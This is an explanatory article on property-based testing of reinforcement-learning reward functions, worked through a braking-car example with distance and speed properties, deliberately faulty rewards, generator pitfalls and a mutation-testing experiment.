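# Property-based tests for reward functions in safety-critical reinforcement learning

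## Reward functions and property-based testing

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. After every action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour towards earning the most reward over time. Ghaffari's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning*, lists robotics, games, electronics, healthcare and water management among the applications. In each, someone has to write the reward function, the rule that produces the number, and if that rule is wrong, the agent learns the wrong task.

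Property-based testing comes from software engineering. A programmer writes a statement that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many random inputs to try to find one that violates it. For a reward function, the statement might be that a braking car must not score better for being closer to a wall. The test doesn't require a trained agent, so a designer can run it before training starts.

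### A car and an obstacle

In a simple example, a car drives straight at a fixed obstacle and has to stop before it. The *state* is the situation at one moment, described here by the car's distance to the obstacle and its speed. The *action* is whatever the agent controls, in this case how hard to brake. The *transition* is the step from one state to the next, which for the car follows from basic physics. If the car is 30 m away at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² for one second, it covers 7.5 m and slows to 5 m/s, so the next state is 22.5 m and 5 m/s.

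The reward function gives a number for that step, from the state reached and the action taken. Suppose the designer picks −1 for every second that ends with the car still moving, +10 for coming to a halt short of the obstacle, and −100 for hitting it. One drive, from the start to the halt or the crash, is an *episode*. The sum of its rewards is the *return*, usually with later rewards discounted:

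$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Three ways of driving from the same start (30 m, 10 m/s) compare as follows.

| Braking | Rewards, second by second | Return, $\gamma = 1$ | Return, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | −1, +10 | 9 | 8.0 |
| 2 m/s² | −1, −1, −1, −1, +10 | 6 | 3.1 |
| none | −1, −1, −100 | −102 | −82.9 |

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In each row of the table, the agent follows a very simple policy of always braking by the same amount. A learning algorithm runs many episodes, estimates the return from each action, and shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

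With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, and that is −1 in all three rows, so nothing in the first second favours braking over coasting. Jueng (2026) has students try this setting in *Q-Learning Lab*, a browser tool for teaching reinforcement learning on a 5 × 5 grid. At $\gamma = 0$, only the squares next to the goal gain positive value, while at 0.95 value spreads over the whole grid.

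### Why a wrong reward goes unnoticed

In the table, hard braking earns more than gentle braking because every second subtracts a point. If the designer cared about the passengers, this is a *specification error*, meaning that the reward function runs as written but does not express what the designer wants. Dropping the minus sign in front of the 100 would cause a different problem. Coasting into the obstacle would then earn −1 − 1 + 100 = 98, far more than any stop. The code would still run without errors and the return would climb during training as usual, so the only symptom would be a car that drives into obstacles.

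Errors subtler than a crash arise because the designer writes the reward for single steps while the agent maximises a sum over many. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) gives this as the reason it is often hard to foresee how a reward will affect the best policy. The agent may "farm" small intermediate rewards or force the episode to end early. A single bad constant can cause such behaviour. In a treasure-hunting task from *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026), cutting the large treasure's reward from 10 to 1.5 made it locally rational for the agent to camp on small treasures instead of crossing to the large one.

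Odd behaviour alone does not show that the reward is at fault. On Jueng's grid, the goal gives a reward of +10, each ordinary step gives −0.1, and falling into a pit normally gives −10. When students change the pit reward to +5, the agent dives into pits because it has not explored enough to find that going to the goal is still the best policy. The nearest pit is four moves from the start, so at $\gamma = 0.95$ it is worth about 4.0, against 6.4 for the goal. At +20, the pit is worth about 16.9, so an agent that dives in has learned the best policy and the reward is at fault. Jueng can separate the two cases only because the grid is small enough to compute the best policy exactly, which is not possible for most driving tasks.

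Training logs can also be misleading. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) deliberately corrupted the data passing between a simulated task and the learning program. These faults affect data transport rather than reward design, but they show that training can continue uninterrupted with wrong values. The log showed a return of 0, the best possible score, when every reward on a standard pendulum task was replaced by zero. The same policies scored between −1196 and −1639 when they were later run on an intact copy of the task.

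There is also reason to expect new mistakes in this part of the software. In *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning*, Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues (2023) say that developers build such applications in an exploratory rather than systematic way, which makes programming errors more likely. In the full text, reprinted in Ghaffari's thesis, they add that many people run and debug the common learning algorithms, whereas the problem definition, including the reward, is new for every task. They base this on their own experience and conversations with other developers, and do not give a count of errors.

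### QuickCheck and the parts of a test

Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, gave property-based testing its usual form. Their tool was a Haskell module of about 300 lines. In one example, they test a list-reversing function against the law that joining two lists and reversing the result gives the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. The programmer writes this law as a small function that returns true or false, and QuickCheck calls it on 100 random inputs. If the programmer forgets to swap the order, QuickCheck might report the lists [2] and [−2, 1] as a counterexample after a single test. Joining them and reversing the result gives [1, −2, 2], but the mistaken law requires [2, 1, −2].

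The law is the *property*, a statement that must hold for every input in a stated range. The code that draws the random lists is the *generator*, and the pair of lists that breaks the law is a *counterexample*. Many properties also need a *precondition*, a condition the input must meet for the property to apply. For example, inserting a number into an ordered list should produce an ordered list, but the result for an unordered list doesn't matter. QuickCheck discards inputs that do not meet the precondition and draws again, trying up to 1,000 candidates by default.

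Preconditions can leave mostly trivial test cases. Claessen and Hughes found that only 19 of 100 random lists that met an "ordered" condition had more than one element, since a short random list is much more likely to be in order by chance. An insertion function that works only on lists of at most one element would have passed the other 81 cases. For a different program, over 95% of the accepted cases were trivial, and they warn of a "false sense of security". To avoid this, they wrote a generator that builds suitable inputs directly.

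Suppose a property of a reward function compares two car states at equal speed. A generator that draws the two speeds separately will produce almost no usable pairs, because two random decimals hardly ever match. Drawing one speed and using it in both states solves this.

Random counterexamples also tend to be messy, so a tool can search for a simpler input that still fails, a process known as *shrinking*. The original QuickCheck lacked it; Claessen and Hughes report it as an extension by Andy Gill. Today's libraries often include it, including Hypothesis for Python, as *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) explains. For example, a car reward with a flipped sign might first fail on 17.38 m against 41.09 m at 8.61 m/s. Shrinking might reduce this to 0 m against 1 m at a standstill, which makes the flipped sign much easier to spot.

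### Between a single example and a proof

An ordinary unit test checks one input against one expected output, while a property-based test checks a rule over many inputs. *Teralizer* (2025) illustrates the difference with the absolute value function. The test abs(0) = 0 is one case of the property that abs(x) = x for every x ≥ 0. A function that always returns 0 passes the test but violates the property for every positive x.

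A proof covers every input, and for a simple formula it can be short. Suppose the reward is $-v/d$, with speed $v$ and distance $d > 0$. At a fixed speed, increasing $d$ makes $v/d$ smaller or leaves it at zero, so the reward never falls as the distance grows. Reward functions in practice have thresholds, special cases and calls to a simulator, which make proofs long. Model checking, an exhaustive automatic search of a model's reachable states, can also cover every case if there is a model small enough to search.

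A property-based test samples. When every case passes, the result is evidence for those cases only, as *From Prose to Properties* (2026) puts it. How good is the evidence? If a fault shows up on a share $p$ of the inputs that the generator produces, then $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a fault affects 1% of inputs, 100 random draws miss it 37% of the time and 500 draws miss it less than 1% of the time. If it affects 0.1% of inputs, even 500 draws miss it about 61% of the time. Random testing therefore usually finds broad mistakes, such as a flipped sign, but often misses narrow ones, such as a wrong value in a thin band of distances, unless the generator samples that band more heavily.

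Testing works well before proof. Claessen and Hughes tested new hardware circuits for obvious bugs before calling a theorem prover, which could take a long time on a circuit such as a 32-bit multiplier. If a quick test finds a counterexample, the property is false and there is no need to run the prover.

### Which state should score higher

Every test needs an *oracle*, something that decides whether a result is correct. Often it is a table of expected outputs or an older version of the program, but neither helps much with a new reward function. No single reward is clearly right for a car 22.5 m from an obstacle at 5 m/s. The −1 in the example above was a free choice, and −2 might have worked as well. But a designer can usually say at once whether the car should score at least as well at 22.5 m as at 10 m, other things equal. Properties need only that kind of answer. The test calls the reward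 function twice and compares the two numbers, so nobody has to know what either number should be.

Comparisons of this kind are statements about monotonicity, that is, about whether the output moves in one direction as an input grows. *Weak* monotonicity allows the reward to stay equal as the input changes. *Strict* monotonicity requires it to change. Here are three possible rewards at the same speed and the same braking:

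| Distance to obstacle | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 20 m | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 30 m | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Reward A rises at every step, so it is strictly increasing with distance, and therefore also weakly increasing. Reward B is only weakly increasing, because it gives the same reward at 20 m and 30 m. Reward C drops between 20 m and 30 m, so it is neither.

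Both weak and strict properties have drawbacks. A strict property would reject the earlier example reward, which gives −1 to any moving car whether it is 22.5 m or 10 m away, although nothing is obviously wrong with that. A reward that is zero everywhere, like the one Gou and Lu gave their learning program, would pass every weak comparison of states.

The car's reward function can be expected to satisfy two weak properties. The *distance property* is that, at equal speed and action, being farther from the obstacle never gives a lower reward. The *speed property* is that, at equal position and action, being slower never gives a lower reward. Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues published both properties in 2023 for their own braking car.

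The "equal" clauses are essential. Braking at 5 m/s², a car 40 m away at 30 m/s needs 90 m to stop and will crash, while a car 20 m away at 2 m/s needs only 0.4 m. A sensible reward may well rank the nearer car higher, and because of these clauses, neither property forbids it.

The properties also do not hold for every car. Someone who trains a car to park close to a wall wants the reward to rise as the gap closes, at least up to a point, and would be right to reject the distance property. Claessen and Hughes found that the errors their tests uncovered were split about evenly among mistakes in the generator, the stated property and the program itself. A reward test can likewise fail because of a mistake in the generator, the property or the reward function.

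## Two reward properties for a car braking before an obstacle

The distance and speed properties come from the running example in *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning*, a car that learns to brake. They take up only a few lines because Varshosaz and colleagues focus on tests that work for any task or any learning algorithm, which other developers can reuse. But the paper gives the car's full definition, including its motion and reward, so readers can work out by hand whether the reward satisfies the two properties and which mistakes in it the properties would reveal.

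### The car as a learning problem

The car example comes from Vardhan and Sztipanovits's *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022). They trained a simulated car to stop for an obstacle 100 m ahead and wanted to find the rare failures that remained after training. On a road with a patch of varying friction, random search needed about 30,000 simulated drives on average to find one failure, twice as many as the car had driven in training.

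Varshosaz and colleagues use a much smaller version and test the definition of the task rather than the trained controller. A state consists of a position $p$ between 0 and 15 and a speed $v$ between 0 and 10, both without units. Position increases in the direction of travel. The obstacle is at 10, so a car at position 10 or beyond has crashed.

The agent chooses among seven decelerations: −10, −5, −2.5, −0.5, −0.05, −0.01 and −0.001. It cannot choose zero, but −0.001 is practically coasting. If the car brakes with deceleration $a$ for a time step of length $\delta$, its new position and speed are

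$$p' = p + v\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a\delta^2, \qquad v' = v + a\delta.$$

The paper leaves $\delta$ open. All calculations below use $\delta = 1$.

The reward depends on the state $s$ that the car reaches and on the deceleration that took it there:

$$R(s, a) = \begin{cases} -100 & \text{if } p \ge 10 \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A crash earns a reward of −100, and any other step earns a negative reward equal in size to the car's deceleration. Suppose the car starts at position 0 with speed 10. If it brakes as hard as it can, it stops at position 5 after one step and earns −10. If it coasts, it reaches position 9.9995 and earns −0.001, but it hits the obstacle in the next step and earns −100. Coasting earns more in the first step but much less over the whole drive, and the designer wants the agent to learn this.

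The learning algorithm receives position and speed rounded down to multiples of five, which leaves only 12 combinations. The reward still uses the exact position.

### The properties in symbols

Take any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$, with positions $p_1$ and $p_2$ and speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$, and any deceleration $a$. The distance property, equation 25 in the paper, is

$$p_1 \le p_2 \;\text{ and }\; v_1 = v_2 \;\Longrightarrow\; R(s_1, a) \ge R(s_2, a).$$

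The speed property, equation 26, is

$$p_1 = p_2 \;\text{ and }\; v_1 \le v_2 \;\Longrightarrow\; R(s_1, a) \ge R(s_2, a).$$

Both properties compare cars that have just braked equally hard. Varshosaz and colleagues justify one on the grounds that a car farther away can brake in time more easily, and the other on the grounds that a slower car is easier to stop.

Their wording is a little stronger than their formulas. They write that the reward is larger the farther the car is from the obstacle, which sounds like strict monotonicity, but the formulas use ≥ and so allow equal rewards. A test that used > instead would reject the paper's own reward, because cars at positions 2 and 6 that brake at 2.5 both earn −2.5.

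Another easy mistake is to replace position with distance from the obstacle, $|10 - p|$. A car at 9 is then 1 away and a crashed car at 13 is 3 away, so the test would pass only if the crashed car scored at least as well as the car at 9. The published formula avoids this by comparing positions along the road.

The distance property would not suit the car's original version, in which Vardhan and Sztipanovits gave the highest reward for braking in a region around 5 to 10 m. A car that stopped much earlier therefore scored lower.

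### Why the published reward satisfies both

Varshosaz and colleagues test the properties on random inputs but give no proof. A proof for this reward needs only two cases. It compares two states with $p_1 \le p_2$, the same speed and the same deceleration $a$.

- If $p_2 < 10$, then $p_1 < 10$ as well. Neither car has crashed, so both earn $a$.
- If $p_2 \ge 10$, the car at $p_2$ earns −100. The car at $p_1$ earns either −100 or $a$, and $a$ is never below −10. Its reward is therefore at least −100.

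In both cases $R(s_1, a) \ge R(s_2, a)$, so the distance property holds. The second case works because the reward for a crash is no higher than the reward for the hardest braking. The property holds exactly when the crash reward is −10 or lower. The argument does not depend on the obstacle's position, so it would also work with the obstacle at 3 or 14 instead of 10.

Two cars at the same position have either both crashed or both not crashed, so with the same deceleration they earn the same reward, whatever their speeds. The speed property therefore holds, but only as an equality, and the opposite property, that a faster car never earns less, holds too. Any reward that depends only on position and deceleration passes the speed test, however badly designed it is, so a designer learns nothing about such a reward from seeing it pass.

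This does not make the reward wrong. A car at position 9.9 with speed 9 cannot avoid the obstacle, yet it earns the same for that step as a car standing still at 9.9. One step later, the fast car crashes and earns −100. The agent maximises the return, which includes this penalty, so it can still learn that speed is dangerous.

### How speed affects the next reward

Speed does matter for where the car ends up. Take two cars at position 5 that both brake at 2.5 for one step:

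| Speed at the start | Position reached | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 + 5 − 1.25 = 8.75 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 5 + 10 − 1.25 = 13.75 | −100 |

A test can use this by comparing the states before the step instead of after it. The speed property then requires that, of two cars that start at the same position and brake equally hard, the slower one never earns less for the step. At position 5 with a deceleration of 2.5, the car crashes if its speed is 6.25 or more, so speeds of 6 and 7 lead to different rewards.

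The published reward also satisfies this version, and the reason applies more widely. According to the equations of motion, a car that starts farther along or faster never ends up farther back or slower. So if the first car starts no farther along and no faster than the second, then $p_1' \le p_2'$ and $v_1' \le v_2'$. Applying first the distance property and then the speed property gives

$$R(p_1', v_1', a) \;\ge\; R(p_2', v_1', a) \;\ge\; R(p_2', v_2', a).$$

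Any reward that satisfies both original properties at every position and speed the car can reach therefore also satisfies the versions that compare starting states. If a reward passes the original tests but fails one of those versions, the mistake is in the code that moves the car.

In the program by Varshosaz and colleagues, a single function call moves the car and returns both the new state and the reward. A tester who calls this function for two cars and compares the rewards is therefore comparing starting states. To test the formulas as printed, the tester needs to call the reward function on its own.

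### Six faulty rewards

A correct reward satisfies both properties, but a test is useful only if faulty rewards fail it. The six faults below are not from the paper. Each changes one detail of the published reward, and the results follow from the definitions above.

| Fault | Reward | Distance property |
|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty with the wrong sign | +100 if $p \ge 10$, otherwise $a$ | Fails. Braking at 2.5, a car at 9 earns −2.5 and a car at 12 earns +100. |
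| Reversed comparison | −100 if $p < 10$, otherwise $a$ | Fails. Braking at 2.5, a car at 9 earns −100 and a car at 12 earns −2.5. |
| Crash penalty too small | −1 if $p \ge 10$, otherwise $a$ | Fails. Braking at 5, a car at 9 earns −5 and a car at 12 earns −1. |
| No crash penalty | $a$ everywhere | Holds |
| Reward for harsh braking | −100 if $p \ge 10$, otherwise $-a$ | Holds |
| Obstacle in the wrong place | −100 if $p \ge 12$, otherwise $a$ | Holds |

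The speed property holds for all six faulty rewards because none of them depends on speed. The distance property fails for three of them. In each of the three counterexamples, one car is in front of the obstacle and the other is past it. A test that only tried positions below 10 would pass all six.

The penalty of −1 is the easiest of the three to overlook because it is negative, as a penalty should be. Yet a car that starts at position 0 with speed 10 loses 10 points by stopping and only 1.001 by coasting into the obstacle, so the agent would learn to crash. The test detects this only at decelerations of 2.5, 5 or 10. At the four gentler decelerations, crashing still loses more points than braking.

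If the penalty is raised only until the test passes, crashing can still have a higher return than stopping. A crash reward of −11 satisfies both properties, since it is below −10. But with a discount factor of 0.9, coasting from the same start gives a return of −0.001 − 0.9 × 11 = −9.901, while stopping gives −10. Crashing is slightly better because its penalty arrives one step later and is discounted. The two properties compare single rewards, so they cannot detect this. With the published penalty of −100, crashing gives a return of about −90, far below that of stopping.

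#### A missing crash penalty

If the designer forgets the crash penalty, a crashed car receives the same reward as any other car that brakes equally hard. Both properties allow equal rewards, so both hold. The agent has no reason to avoid the obstacle and will coast into it.

A property that rules this out has to be strict. For any two states and any two decelerations $a$ and $b$, it requires

$$p_1 < 10 \le p_2 \;\Longrightarrow\; R(s_1, a) > R(s_2, b).$$

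The property requires every crash to score lower than every step without a crash, however hard the car brakes in either. The published reward satisfies this because every crash scores below −10, the lowest reward it gives without a crash. Without the crash penalty, the property fails because a car at 9 and a car at 12 that brake equally hard earn the same reward.

#### A reward for harsh braking

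Decelerations are negative numbers, so a stray minus sign turns the penalty for braking into a bonus. The hardest braking then receives a reward of +10, and near-coasting receives +0.001. Both published properties compare two states at the same deceleration, so they never compare hard braking with gentle braking. Counting crashes after training might not reveal the fault either, since a car that always brakes as hard as it can will often stop in time, although its passengers would feel the hard braking.

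The missing property keeps the state fixed and changes the deceleration:

$$a \le b \;\Longrightarrow\; R(s, a) \le R(s, b).$$

In the same state, gentler braking must never score lower than harder braking. The faulty reward fails this property because it gives +10 for braking at 10 and +0.5 for braking at 0.5. Varshosaz and colleagues say that the reward should penalise abrupt braking, so the property states a requirement they already had. They describe the properties they print as a few cases, and their full test suite may well include something similar.

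#### An obstacle in the wrong place

Suppose the reward function places the obstacle at 12 although it is really at 10. A car that starts at position 5 with speed 7 and brakes at 2.5 reaches 10.75. It has hit the obstacle, but it earns −2.5, the same reward as if it had not. Both properties still hold, because the proof of the distance property works for an obstacle anywhere on the road.

The strict crash property detects this fault too. A car at position 9 that brakes at 10 earns −10, while a car at position 11 that brakes at 0.5 earns −0.5, although it has crashed. If the reward function placed the obstacle too early, at position 8, both cars would earn −100, so the strict comparison would fail again.

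This only works if the test gets the obstacle's position from somewhere other than the reward function. If both read the same wrong constant, the test won't catch the mistake. Such a mistake is easy to imagine even in this small example, because the paper puts the obstacle at position 10 and describes that as the rightmost edge of its drawing of the state space, but the drawing extends to 15.

#### What the published properties add

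The strict crash property also rejects the wrong sign, the reversed comparison and the penalty of −1. Together with the property about gentle braking, it detects all six faults. The two published properties are not needed to detect these faults, but they become useful once the reward has more terms.

Suppose a designer wants to encourage progress and adds the position to the reward for every step without a crash. Braking at 0.5 then earns 1.5 at position 2 and 7.5 at position 8. The crash and braking properties hold, but the distance property fails. The designer then has to decide whether they intend to give a bonus for approaching the obstacle.

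The speed property needs a reward that depends on speed. For example, a designer might penalize faster crashes more, with a reward of $-100 - 10v$ after a crash. This satisfies both published properties. If the designer accidentally writes $-100 + 10v$, a car that has crashed at position 12 with speed 2 gets −80 and one with speed 8 gets −20. The speed property fails because the slower car has the lower reward.

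### The physics of braking

A reward function can only be as good as the positions it receives. Varshosaz and colleagues therefore also state three properties of the car's motion, equations 22 to 24. Written for a car that moves from position $p$ with speed $v$ to position $p'$, they are:

- The position never becomes negative: $p' \ge 0$.
- Braking does not move a stopped car: if $v = 0$, then $p' = p$.
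- Braking does not move a car backwards: if $v > 0$, then $p' \ge p$.

These are worth testing even though they sound obvious, because all three reflect bugs that Varshosaz and colleagues say they encountered in their first physics model.

The paper's equations of motion still have the same problem. They apply the full deceleration for the whole time step, even after the car has stopped, so braking can move the car backwards. A car at position 5 with speed 1 that brakes at 10 ends up at position 5 + 1 − 5 = 1 with speed −9, having moved backwards by 4. The other two properties fail for the same reason. A stopped car at position 5 ends up at 0, and a car at position 2 with speed 1 ends up at −2.

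Neither reward property reveals this fault, because both take the state reached as given, but the fault can change the reward. Suppose a car at position 9.5 with speed 4.9 decelerates at 10. It needs a distance of 4.9² / 20 ≈ 1.2 to stop, so it hits the obstacle. Under the printed equations, however, it passes through the obstacle and back within a single step, ending at 9.5 + 4.9 − 5 = 9.4. The agent therefore receives −10 instead of −100, even though the reward function is correct.

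The usual fix is to end the motion when the car stops, so the car moves for $\delta$ or $v/|a|$, whichever is shorter. In the first example, it stops after 0.1 at position 5.05. In the second, it reaches 10.7, and the reward function registers the crash.

#### Whether the program has the same fault

The project's public repository, *SQUARE Symsim*, has one file for the car and another for its tests. *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning (Supplementary Material)* (2023) archives the source with a virtual machine for repeating the experiments. The question matters beyond this car because developers who follow the repository's instructions start a new task by copying the two car files.

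Indirect evidence suggests that the program does more than the printed equations. Varshosaz and colleagues print in full a test for backward motion, which draws speeds between 0 and 10 and picks one of the seven decelerations. Under the printed equations with a time step of 1, a car moves backwards whenever its speed is below half the deceleration. If the draws are uniform, that happens in about 13% of cases, and a run of 100 draws would miss it only about once in a million runs, so a program that used only those equations would almost certainly fail the test. But Varshosaz and colleagues later planted faults in the program and counted a failed test as a detection, which only makes sense if the original program passes.

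The other sign comes from a later study in Ghaffari's thesis, which analysed the branches of a braking-car simulator and divided the state space accordingly. Some of the resulting regions have a nonlinear relation between position and speed. The printed equations would not produce one at a fixed deceleration and time step, because the line between crashing and not crashing is then straight:

$$p + v\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a\delta^2 = 10.$$

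If the motion ends when the car stops, the line becomes a curve for cars that stop within the step:

$$p + \frac{v^2}{2|a|} = 10.$$

The nonlinear regions are therefore consistent with a simulator that includes the correction. This is not conclusive, because the later simulator may differ from the 2023 program. Anyone who implements the car model from the printed equations should still add the correction.

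#### Mistakes in the properties themselves

Two of the three printed physics formulas would miss the faults they describe if applied literally. Each formula covers pairs of states and has a precondition meant to select the pairs where the car can get from one to the other. In the formula for negative positions, the precondition is that the probability density of the move is at least 0, which excludes nothing because a density is never negative. The other two formulas require it to be greater than 0, which suggests a misprint. Correcting it would not help much, because the formula only covers states with positions between 0 and 15, none of which are negative.

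The formula for backward motion has a similar gap. A car that moves backwards under the printed equations always ends the step with a negative speed, as in the example with −9. The declared state space only contains speeds from 0 to 10, so the formula never covers such a state. The executable test avoids this problem because it moves the car and compares the two positions, whatever the new speed is.

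Varshosaz and colleagues also have a more general test that would detect the speed of −9. It checks that every state the car reaches rounds to one of the 12 combinations available to the learning algorithm. Position 1 and speed −9 round down to 0 and −10, which is not one of them.

#### When a drive counts as finished

The rule for ending an episode can also undermine a correct reward. In the paper, an episode ends when the car has stopped or crashed, and the definition applies this rule to the rounded state. Every speed below 5 rounds down to 0, so the rule, read literally, treats a car still moving at 4.5 as stopped.

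Suppose a car starts at position 3.5 with speed 7 and brakes at 2.5. After one step it is at 9.25 with speed 4.5. Even with the hardest braking, the car would need a distance of about 1.01 to stop, and only 0.75 is left, so a crash is unavoidable. But the drive is already over, and the car's total reward is −2.5. The agent would learn that this is a good way to brake. The distance and speed properties hold throughout, since neither involves the end of the drive.

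Another of the paper's general tests would point to the problem. It requires that no drive start in a state that already counts as finished. In the printed example, the car can start anywhere in the state space with equal probability, including past the obstacle. Only starts below position 10 with a speed of at least 5 meet the requirement. These make up one third of the state space, so a test with even a handful of random starts would almost certainly report an error.

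## Running the properties as tests, and how many faults they caught

A person can check a reward by hand if it fits on two lines, but longer rewards need a program to make the comparisons. Varshosaz and colleagues wrote their program as part of symsim, about 2,300 lines of Scala 3 that contain three learning algorithms, nine learning problems including the braking car, and the tests for all of them. ScalaCheck, a Scala library in the style of QuickCheck, draws the test inputs.

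### Generic and specific tests

*Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* separates generic tests, which every learning problem should pass, from tests that apply to only one problem. Two of the generic tests, described above, check that every state the car reaches rounds to one the learning algorithm knows and that no drive starts in a finished state. Another lets an agent act at random and fails if the episode has not ended within a set number of steps.

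One generic property does involve the reward. It requires every value the agent has stored to still fit into an ordinary floating-point number after a number of learning updates. An overflow is effectively a sign that learning diverges, which excessively large rewards can cause. But a crash reward of +100 is far below the limit, so this test would still pass if a car earned points for crashing. Whether a car should score higher near an obstacle or far from it depends on the task, so a generic test cannot check it.

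The braking car has 17 tests, of which six are generic and eleven are specific to the car. Adding a test takes little code. According to the instructions in *SQUARE Symsim*, the developer writes a title and a statement that is true or false.

### The distance property as code

In the style of the printed test for backward motion, the distance property looks like this:

```scala
val positions = Gen.choose[Double](0.0, 15.0)  // both sides of the obstacle at 10
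val speeds    = Gen.choose[Double](0.0, 10.0)
val actions   = Gen.oneOf(-10.0, -5.0, -2.5, -0.5, -0.05, -0.01, -0.001)

forAll(positions, positions, speeds, actions) { (x, y, v, a) =>
  val behind = CarState(v, x min y)            // the car farther back
  val ahead  = CarState(v, x max y)            // the car farther along, same speed v
  reward(behind, a) >= reward(ahead, a)
}
```

The first three lines are the generators, and the last line is the property. `forAll` corresponds to "for any two states and any deceleration" in the formula, except that ScalaCheck samples values instead of covering them all. `reward` stands for a function that computes only the reward. A developer would have to split it off from the function that also moves the car.

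The code doesn't check the formula's two preconditions, $p_1 \le p_2$ and $v_1 = v_2$, because it ensures they hold by sorting the two positions and using a single speed for both cars. For the speed property, it uses a single position for both cars and puts the two speeds in order.

### Correct properties that test nothing

Two speeds drawn separately almost never match, so a developer who makes their equality a precondition gets no usable pairs. With ScalaCheck's precondition operator, the library discards every pair and eventually gives up, which alerts the developer to the problem. If the developer instead writes "the speeds differ, or the reward is in order", the statement is true for every pair generated, and the test reports 100 passes. This is a *vacuous pass*, meaning that the test passes although none of the inputs tried could have revealed a violation.

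In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) call a constraint *relational* when it ties one input to another. The ready-made generators in Hypothesis, the Python library, draw each value independently, so a relational constraint usually needs a custom generator.

The cars being compared need positions from a suitable range as well as a shared speed. The default generator that Varshosaz and colleagues print for the car draws positions between 0 and the largest floating-point number, about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$. The obstacle is at 10, so practically every car this generator produces has crashed, and comparing two crashed cars cannot test whether crashing is worse than stopping. Their backward-motion test instead uses positions from 0 to 10. That range suits a test about motion but not the distance property, because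 a car counts as crashed only at 10 or above, and almost none of these cars have crashed.

With positions from 0 to 15, a car is in front of the obstacle with probability 2/3 and past it with probability 1/3. The two cars are on different sides in

$$2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{4}{9}$$

of all pairs. The effect on the wrong-sign fault from the previous section, a crash reward of +100, is drastic:

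| Positions drawn from | Pairs on different sides of the obstacle | Distance test on the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to the largest number | practically none | passes |
| 0 to 10 | practically none | passes |
| 0 to 15 | 44% | fails, typically within two or three draws |

The property is identical in all three rows.

Another way to keep the 0 to 10 range is to compare starting states. If the test moves both cars before comparing their rewards, some cars will drive into the obstacle during the step. Assuming a time step of 1 and that a car stays put once it has stopped, the two cars end up on different sides in about 31% of pairs.

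A developer can guard against vacuous passes by having the test count the pairs that fell on different sides. A cruder check is to break the reward on purpose and see whether the test fails.

### How many draws are enough

If a share $q$ of the generator's inputs reveals a fault, $n$ draws all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$, so the chance of finding it is $1 - (1-q)^n$. When a fault shows up on 0.1% of inputs, 100 draws find it only about 10% of the time. Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default, and Varshosaz and colleagues mention several hundred for their tests.

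$q$ depends as much on the generator as on the size of the fault. The crash reward of +100 has a $q$ of 4/9 with positions from 0 to 15 and practically zero with the other two ranges. The crash penalty of −1 is harder to find than the +100 reward because the test must also draw one of the three hardest decelerations, so $q$ falls to 4/9 × 3/7, or 19%. A hundred draws will still almost certainly find it.

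The number of draws starts to matter when a fault is narrow. Suppose the reward is right except in the last 0.1 before the obstacle, where a car earns 0 whatever it does. To expose this, one car has to land in that strip and the other behind it, which happens in 0.9% of pairs. A run of 100 draws finds the fault 59% of the time. The developer could raise this to 99% by using 500 draws. Or they could take half of all positions from the stretch between 9 and 11, where a braking reward is most likely to go wrong. Then $q$ rises to about 3%, and 100 draws find the fault 96% of the time.

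Repeating a test also helps, provided that every run draws fresh inputs. A project that runs a 100-draw test on each of 30 builds has made 3,000 draws, which gives it a 95% chance of finding a fault that 0.1% of inputs trigger. The drawback is that a test can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code.

### The mutation experiment

Varshosaz and colleagues, too, evaluated their tests by breaking the program on purpose. A tool called Stryker made copies of each learning problem, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as a different comparison operator. It then ran the tests on every mutant. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails and survives if all pass. The *mutation score* is the share of valid mutants killed, counting those that run into a time limit as killed.

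They ran the experiment ten times per problem, because random inputs can change the outcome, and reported the lowest score. The score varied between runs for only two of the eight problems.

| Problem | Tests | Killed | Survived | Invalid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 17 | 25 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Windy grid | 17 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| K-arm bandit | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| Cliff walking | 13 | 31 | 1 | 0 | 97% |
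| Simple maze | 15 | 26 | 2 | 0 | 93% |
| Golf | 12 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Mountain car | 20 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 77% |
| Pumping station | 31 | 43 | 16 | 0 | 73% |

Most of these are textbook exercises, but the pumping station is a real application, a controller for a drinking-water utility with 92,160 states as presented to the learning algorithm. It has the most tests but the lowest score. The score is low partly because some of the code picks an outcome from overlapping intervals, so changing a condition may make no difference that a test could detect. In the other examples, mutants often survived because the generators did not produce extreme values, the same problem described under the previous two headings.

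The effort was modest. The generators total 68 lines of code, nine of them for the car, and a run on the car's mutants took 43 seconds.

The braking car's score of 100% is much weaker support for its reward properties than it seems. When Varshosaz and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the generic tests, the score stayed above 48% for every problem except the pumping station. These tests mostly caught mutants in the code that rounds states and the code that decides when an episode is over. The car-specific tests were therefore needed to catch at most 13 of the car's 25 mutants. There are eleven of these tests, and nobody reports what the distance and speed properties caught.

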